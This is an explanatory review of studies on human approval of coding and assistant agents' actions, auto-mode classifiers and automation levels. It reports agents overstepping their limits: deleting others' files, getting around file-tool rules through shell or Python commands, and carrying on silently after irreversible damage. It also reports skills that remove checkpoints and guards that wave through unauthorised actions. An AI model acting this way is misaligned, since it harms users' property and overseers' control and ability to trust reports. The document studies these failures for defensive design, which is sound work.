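The exemption for file edits explains 51 of the 115 misses. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited a file in the project folder that listed them, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. The mock environment exaggerates this problem, because changing the list counted as deleting the stored files. In most real projects, the stored files would be on a server, and editing a local file wouldn't affect them. The exemption is still a risk for projects that keep live settings in local files.

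Even with the exempt edits excluded, the classifier missed 70% of forbidden changes. Anthropic gives vague requests to clean up branches as an example of what auto mode should block, but auto mode let through 17 of 22 forbidden changes in the branch tasks. Agents completed 32.8% of all tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no guard.

Ji and colleagues consider their result compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests contain different kinds of mistake. Anthropic's test used real oversteps that someone had recognised as wrong at the time or soon afterwards, and in many of them the type of command, such as a force-push, was itself a warning sign. In AmPermBench, permitted and forbidden items appear together under similar names, so the command to cancel a colleague's job looks exactly like the command to cancel the user's own. The difference in false alarms has a similar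 explanation, since most of Anthropic's 10,000 actions were presumably routine, while almost every permitted action in AmPermBench resembled a forbidden one. Users should expect figures closer to Anthropic's when they give precise instructions in their own project, and closer to the benchmark's when they give vague instructions on a shared server.

### Rules that nobody told the guard

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code and added Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's guard missed 54% of forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The guards also blocked many permitted actions. Claude Code's blocked 37% of them, compared with 46% of forbidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two guards did no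 better at distinguishing forbidden actions from permitted ones.

The researchers then looked for the rule that each forbidden action had broken. For 132 of 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets, and the answer key would permit deleting only the user's own files, although the request never mentioned ownership. The new analysis suggests that the answer key often went beyond the user's request, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a mechanical application of that request. A large part of the measured miss rate therefore seems to reflect rules that no guard could have read.

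Both kinds of error fell sharply when the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the request's limits and had the guards judge the same actions again.

| Guard | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

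The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 forbidden actions. With the original requests, its guard missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions. The improvement is much larger than that variation.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. Codex's guard missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

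Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three agents ran the tasks again with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. These are best-case figures because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user would forget some limits and get others wrong.

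This is a strong argument for pausing when a request is ambiguous, because the user knows the rule that the guard lacks. The question would have to be about the missing limit ("only your own files?"), since a user shown only a list of file names may approve a colleague's file by mistake.

Even with the limits stated, Codex's guard made another kind of error. It allowed actions it had rated as poorly authorised because little damage seemed likely. The guard rates separately how well the user's request authorises an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the effect was small, contained or reversible. This approach protects the user's property better than it protects the user's right to decide what the agent may do.

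### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026, up from 93% in March. Kiro users approved 97.1%. Anthropic suggests that many people approve requests by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish this. If the user doesn't want a fraction $p$ of the proposed actions, rejects an unwanted one with probability $r$ and rejects a wanted one with probability $f$, then

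$$\text{share of requests rejected} = pr + (1-p)f$$

Suppose users never reject an action they want, so $f = 0$. A 3% rejection rate could then mean that 3% of actions are unwanted and users catch all of them, or that 22% are unwanted and users catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped. The approval rate alone therefore can't distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones. The experiment with those testers is far better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

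Anthropic's second comparison seems more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read some of what they approve. But a plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for a user to reject it. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users objected to each with an independent probability of 3%, they would reject $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or about 39%, of plans. Users might therefore be equally attentive to plans and to single commands. They may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. The comparison does show that people often have something to say about a plan, and one question at that point takes less attention than 16 separate requests.

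Records of users switching off permission checks are easier to interpret. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks off, as do 13.4% of the Kiro sessions in Amazon's sample. In June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which amounts to approving almost anything. One had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

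These figures help in judging auto mode because they show what it replaces. Auto mode misses 17% of oversteps, but that is a clear improvement for someone who already runs the agent unchecked. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully. The records don't show how many users are in each group, or whether people switched the checks off because of fatigue. Some may be working in a disposable environment where nothing valuable can break.

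People may also supervise in ways that approval records don't capture. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy in practice, experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they stop checking each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. Or they may give the agent longer and harder tasks, which create more occasions to interrupt. Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than a pause for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, because the user may react too late.

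*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure would be the same if every denial were a false alarm. One Gusto engineer recalls that the denials he saw made sense, but nobody appears to have checked whether the rest were correct.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

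Anthropic's most direct evidence from real use comes from examining harm in sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety software had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

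At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is a large difference, and separating requested from unrequested harm makes it more informative than a plain count of accidents. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose serious unrequested harm occurs in 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the software flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, again including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 2.4%. It might flag more auto mode sessions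 because they contain more unusual commands, for example. If Anthropic published the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode, readers could check whether this explains the difference.

Users also choose their own mode, and some base the choice on how risky the work is. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when a session touches live infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If many users switch to manual approval for riskier work, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach severity 7. Those sessions would then show more serious harm even if manual approval were the safer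 method.

Other differences could hide an advantage of auto mode. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A longer session gives the agent more chances to do harm, so a lower rate per session would understate auto mode's advantage. Cautious people may also prefer manual approval, which would make manual sessions safer for reasons unrelated to the approval requests. Comparing the same kinds of task in both modes would help, and assigning the mode at random would settle the question.

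### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. The reports cover 13 coding agents and include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused damage.

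Among the reports that mention whether the user could recover, 40% describe harm that nobody could fully undo, and another 29% describe a difficult recovery. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so an agent's final summary is a poor way for users to learn about damage.

The researchers found that human review had failed in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. One request showed only a command to run a setup script, which contained the harmful instructions. Even an attentive reviewer can't catch harm that the request doesn't show, so some failures that look like alert fatigue are caused by missing information.

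Blocks also failed. In 77 reports, a rule restricted the agent's file tools, but the agent could take the restricted action through a shell command. A related weakness in filters for dangerous commands contributed to 52 reports. For example, a filter that blocks the standard delete command doesn't stop a short Python program that deletes the same file. Over-strict rules caused harm indirectly. One user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

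Such reports show how safeguards fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. People post about a wiped disk and rarely about the approval request that prevented one, so the collection includes almost no cases where pausing worked. The share of reports with automatic approval (80 reports, 28%) also can't be meaningfully compared with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without checks to judge how much risk switching them off adds. The reports come from 13 products over two years, and many describe weaknesses or attacks that involved no ordinary session.

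Zhong and colleagues argue from their findings that the user should decide after the agent has done its work, not before. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on files freely but keeps its changes out of the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews which files changed, which is easier to judge than a list of commands. The agent can also see the effect of each command and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still have rejected it in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less from the user. YoloFS still has to pause before the agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because a leak can't be undone. It also can't hold back an email or a payment.

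## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Approval records can't show how well people review, because nobody knows which of the approved actions they should have rejected. Experimenters can measure this by planting a wrong action and counting how many people stop it. In three such experiments with AI agents in 2026, people stopped from 14% to 76% of the wrong actions.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

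Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a study environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the routine one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

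The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), hardly better than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Alert fatigue probably explains some of this drop, but the late group may also have contained more careless testers, because people who approve everything instantly reach the fiftieth request sooner than people who read each one. Fatigue within the session explains little of the overall failure. If the rate had stayed at 17%, testers would still have missed 83% of the commands, compared with the 86% they missed.

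Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether one in seven testers reads every command or all of them read one command in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully could help only in the first case. Anthropic also doesn't report how many routine commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment, and blocking every command would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, given its 0.4% false-alarm rate in the earlier test on employees' sessions.

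Anthropic sells the product that did better, although the vendor recorded the testers' answers. The artificial project probably matters more, because testers had no files of their own to lose, and developers working on something they care about might read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

A slower decline appears in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, over 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The study did not check which changes deserved approval, so some reviewers may simply have learned which agents they could trust.

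### Approving every action, screening, or setting rules

Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions, reading their private messages, and posting publicly that they were traveling. The approval requests described each action in plain words.

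One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions, letting eight run and sending ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

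| | Approval of every action | Screening, then requests | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The assistant completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when people approved every action and 96.9% with screening. Completion was also high under standing rules, which cut the number of requests by about 40% compared with approving every action. The rules saved only 13 seconds in total, partly because people spent about half a minute setting them, and that estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost).

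Standing rules protected people least because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants had to decide on 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, because a "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. The "never" rules people did set, across all types of action, blocked 11 necessary actions. None of the day's tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule there wouldn't have blocked anything necessary. 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for it, but they couldn't know in advance that the assistant would have no good reason to look.

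The high approval rate that followed is harder to explain. People who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it, which by itself would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't account for the whole difference, because with standing rules 60% of all overreach actions ran, even counting those that "never" rules stopped, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve each action. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt already protected, but Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

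Yan's recruitment also raises a doubt, because 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group were not randomly assigned. After randomly assigning participants to the three groups, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. When Yan repeated the analysis without these late recruits, standing rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), compared with 20 points in the full sample. The late recruits therefore didn't create the effect. The gap between standing rules and screening is less certain, because in the full sample it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

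If the software had blocked the screening group's ten flagged actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions. It would also have stopped three necessary ones: booking the ride, throwing out a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Completion would have dropped to 8 of 11 necessary actions (73%) unless the assistant found another way. Asking kept completion at 97% but let through 46% of the overreach. Many users would accept that exchange if only a $12 insurance policy were at stake, but many wouldn't if it involved their private messages. The model's perfect record shouldn't be taken as typical, since it covers only seven scripted actions.

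Approved overreach isn't necessarily a failure, because it is hard to call an action unauthorized once the user has understood and approved it. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whatever the user thought of it. When people were asked to approve every action, 88% approved the phone call to the airport, and presumably most of them were glad of it.

Other approvals are more troubling because they contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day about how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach requests matched an earlier answer of "never", and people approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or found it easier to say yes. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys wouldn't notice the difference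 in protection between the groups.

### Showing what an action would complete

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

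The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one of four approval screens. The first showed a short description of the action. The second gave the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer them to the auditor, without indicating whether this broke the user's rule. Each person judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all.

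| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last. Most of the drop came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect, instead of leaving reviewers to work it out from the log, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the statement may have made no difference. It seemed to save reviewers a few seconds compared with the log, but it didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7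 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests, 14.2% with the last screen compared with 8.3% with the first. This was worthwhile in the experiment because half the requests were unsafe. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, replacing the short description with the combined effect would, at the same rates, prevent about three unsafe actions and cause about 58 more wrong refusals. An unsafe action would have to be about 19 times as harmful as a wrong refusal to justify the change, before counting nearly five extra hours of reviewing. Many deletions and data leaks would be that harmful, but routine edits wouldn't. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also catch fewer of them.

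In the experiment, the statement of the combined effect was always accurate, but a deployed system would depend on software that traces where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software recognized 107 of 120 violations. They also let the software block any action it flagged or couldn't assess, without asking anyone. Across two agents, the number of attacked runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 110 of 240 to 13, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206.

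That result is stronger than any the approval screens achieved, although the agents and the volunteers didn't face identical cases. If software can establish that an action breaks a rule the user has stated, there seems to be little reason to ask a person to look for the same violation. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases the software can't determine and pointing out what evidence is missing. This would matter most where records are incomplete. When the researchers removed some records, blocking every undetermined case reduced completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

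### What reviewers notice

Interrupting people helps, but most still miss the problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Among people shown a single notice at the start, 8.6% spotted anything unusual, compared with 20.0% of those shown a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those shown a dialog that stopped the work when the output was suspicious. The paper reports two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

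The dialog worked best where people could easily check the result. For a cover letter, it raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40%, but for a travel booking with a manipulated price, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Warnings can also backfire, since people who saw the reminders or dialogs but missed the attack often reported trusting the agent more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Yan's rule-setters may have reacted similarly.

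Clearer displays may also give people misplaced confidence in an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy better when the screen stated the combined effect. Both studies had too few participants to settle the question.

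*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 people working alone on manipulative websites with the same people supervising recordings of an agent. Supervision raised the rate at which people avoided preselected harmful settings from 33% to 80%. Across 16 kinds of manipulation, avoidance rose for 10, stayed the same for four and fell for two. Part of the improvement came from people abandoning tasks when the agent did something unexpected, so they also got less done.

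Unlike Anthropic's testers, the participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. But each supervised only eight short tasks and had little else to do. They tended to look only at the option the agent had chosen. Several wanted the agent to offer a few products and let them pick, which would give them more say than approving or rejecting a single purchase.

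People also refuse things an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), about 200 people decided which personal data an assistant could use. They shared unnecessary data much more often than they withheld necessary data. But they were more guarded with sensitive items, and withheld social security numbers about 46% of the time when a task required them. They seem to have judged how private the data was more readily than whether the task needed it. Some of these refusals were surely deliberate, since a user may prefer to leave a task unfinished rather than share the number.

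A well-timed approval request can save time overall. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes in long tasks. Checking at selected points, instead of only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.5%, because people caught errors before the agent built on them. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred checking along the way. These were ordinary mistakes rather than dangerous actions, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that has misread what the user wants.

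### Why people stopped 14% in one experiment and 60% in another

Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants both faced a request for every action that needed approval, yet their results differ by 46 percentage points.

| | Anthropic | Yan, approval of every action | Hossain and colleagues, short description | Hossain and colleagues, combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | one per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
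| Wrong actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Proper actions refused | not reported | 5.9% | 8.3% | 14.2% |

One obvious difference is the wording. Yan's participants saw "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers saw a command and had to work out what it would do. The testers were professionals in a coding study, so many could presumably have understood the command if they had stopped to think.

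The two groups were also doing different jobs. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and each request interrupted it. Li and colleagues' participants were also busy with a task. In the group given only an initial notice, few spotted anything wrong, even though they were reading ordinary documents rather than commands. One said they had been "more focused on solving problems". Plain language alone would probably not have brought Anthropic's testers up to 60%.

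Wrong actions were also much rarer in Anthropic's test. Someone who has just refused a lounge pass has more reason to read the next request carefully than someone who has approved 40 harmless commands and learned that reading them is a waste of time. Neither experiment had real stakes, but people can more easily imagine an assistant reading their own messages than worry about a stranger's test project.

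The experiments' different definitions of a wrong action should have narrowed the gap between their results. Hardly anyone would defend running a clearly dangerous command, but many of Yan's participants evidently wanted the phone call to the airport. Excluding that call, people in the approve-everything group blocked 68% of overreach. Anthropic's testers therefore did worse on actions that were easier to condemn. Because so many conditions differed at once, the two experiments can't show how much each condition contributed to the gap.

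### How much better requests could help

Hossain and colleagues give the best estimate of what a better approval request can achieve, because they kept the type of task and the share of unsafe requests the same across screens. Better information cut the rate of unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. The people who still approved unsafe actions had been shown all the relevant facts. Some didn't understand those facts (comprehension with the best screen was 82%), and others may have disagreed about what the user's instruction forbade.

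In Yan's experiment, all three groups read identical wording, but approval of overreach ranged from 40% to 67%. Those differences must come from something other than the description of the action, such as what people had decided earlier or how many requests they had seen. Even with a clear description, 35% of people in the approve-everything group let the assistant read their private messages. An agent's request can suggest that the action is useful, and anyone who refuses it takes responsibility for holding up the work.

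Anthropic's experiment can't be divided this way. A useful follow-up would keep the coding work and the single dangerous command but tell half the testers in plain words what the command does, for example "this permanently deletes the customer database". If those testers still approved it, rewording requests would help little, and developers would do better to ask for approval less often or block such commands outright.

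When a guard should ask a person for approval depends heavily on how well people respond to such requests. In the earlier branch example, asking a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers was the best choice only when the action had a 0.7% to 2.1% chance of being unwanted. If the reviewer stops 76% of unwanted actions, as people did with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, that range widens to 0.1% to 7.3%.

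*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone and let users choose between refusing that one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who won't let an agent open a password file may also want to forbid every other way of getting the password, which a "deny" button doesn't convey.

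### Corrections that nobody mentions

None of the three main experiments tested silent correction. Every wrong action either ran as proposed or didn't run, so the results can't show whether people would notice or object to an edited action.

The closest evidence is from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in a way that still passed the study's hidden checks. People readily found the visible failures but often missed the subtler defects, and remained confident in the result. If people overlook defects in work they are supposed to check, they will probably also overlook a missing email recipient or a substituted flight time.

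Yan's scripted day could test whether people notice and accept a guard's corrections. The guard could save the lounge pass as a suggestion instead of buying it, or shorten the public post to a private note, and tell only half the participants about the change. Yan already asked people at the end of the day which completed actions they hadn't wanted. Asking the same about the edited actions would show how often people accept a correction, and asking them to recall what the assistant did would show how often they notice one.

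## Laboratory and simulator studies of people supervising automation

Experiments on people who approve AI agents' actions are recent, and few isolate why reviewers miss problems. Psychologists and engineers have studied people supervising machines since the 1970s, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and simulated air traffic control. Their results help explain why supervisors fail, but can't show how often people approve AI agents' actions.

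### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator could share control of an unmanned undersea vehicle with a computer. They proposed a ten-level scale, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their version maps onto AI agents roughly as follows.

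| Level | What the computer does | Counterpart with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help | the user works alone |
| 2 | offers every option | the agent lists all the flights |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | the agent offers three flights |
| 4 | suggests one option | the agent recommends a flight and the user books it |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if the person approves | pause |
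| 6 | allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | timed veto |
| 7 | acts, then always informs the person | disclosed correction |
| 8 | acts, and informs the person only if asked | silent correction recorded in a log the user can open |
| 9 | acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | correction that the agent may or may not mention |
| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person | correction that the user has no way to discover |

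From level 7 upward, the person cannot approve or veto an action before it runs, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. A Claude Code hook that rewrites a command and notes the reason in a debug log is at level 8. Showing the user the same note at the time would move the hook to level 7, though the same rewritten command would run.

The scale describes how actions get carried out, so it has no row for blocking. But a guard that blocks an action also decides without the user, so the upper levels still apply. If the guard notifies the user of the block, it is at level 7. If the agent decides whether to mention the block in its closing report, the setup is closer to level 9, and the user may be as badly informed as after a silent correction.

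The scale also has no level for a reviewer who changes the proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two products that allow this. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to an operator, who can then change an action's parameters, and the LangChain framework lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Being able to edit gives the reviewer more control than level 5 does, although the computer still makes the first proposal.

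An agent can also operate with less oversight than its nominal level implies. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the surrounding software enforces some of a coding agent's checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions to stop. A skill, a set of instructions that a user adds to an agent, can remove the second kind. The user may then believe that the agent still asks before acting when it no longer does.

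Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension, the stage of work being automated. A machine can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry the action out, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment automated the analysis by stating what an action would complete and left the choice to the reviewer, whereas a guard that blocks actions automates the choice too.

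### When consent fails

Aviation researchers call the equivalent of a pause "management by consent", in which the automation proposes a change and makes it only if the pilot agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well this works with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in.

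In some descents, the clearance contained incompatible goals. For instance, it might require a height and a speed that the aircraft could not both reach in time. In others, the clearance was sound, but the automation implemented it inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They were particularly bad at detecting faulty implementation, and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

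That last result is directly relevant to overreach. A user who agrees to "clean up old branches" checks the approval request against what they expect to happen. If the agent's command also deletes the copies on the shared server, the request still includes everything the user expected, so nothing prompts a second look. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. An approval request that lists everything an action will change addresses the poor feedback. It helps less with the difficulty in predicting, because a reviewer with no clear expectation can't tell which of the listed changes is extra.

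Sarter, Woods and Billings used the term "automation surprises" for moments when a system departs from its operator's expectations. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* recounts that investigators have linked several fatal crashes to problems between crews and their automation. Modes are one source of trouble. On early Airbus A320s, a pilot who entered 33 on a single knob could command a descent of 3.3 degrees or one of 3,300 feet per minute, depending on the mode. A pilot who mistook the mode could therefore command a dangerous descent by entering a number that was sensible for the mode they had in mind.

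Silent correction creates the same kind of mismatch by design, because the user keeps planning around the action they requested after a different one has taken effect. The risk is greatest when the user takes another step that depends on the original action, such as telling a client that the report has gone to everyone on the list. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of software overriding people who did not know what it was doing.

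### More automation, worse recovery

If users approve fewer actions, they may be less able to step in when something goes wrong. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues trace it to a 2014 meta-analysis that Onnasch led.

The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. Tau runs from −1, when the rankings are in opposite order, to +1, when they agree.

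| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work and probably reduced workload, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). It also left people less aware of what was going on and worse at taking over from the automation.

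The trade-off looked much steeper when automation moved from analyzing a situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation as a by-product. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so more experiments are needed before product designers rely on the −0.90.

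In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18 experiments, the 30 participants performed best when the machine carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed on the same task, participants who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found a similar drawback in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In their experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting software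 resolved these missed conflicts faster than students whose software normally resolved conflicts for them.

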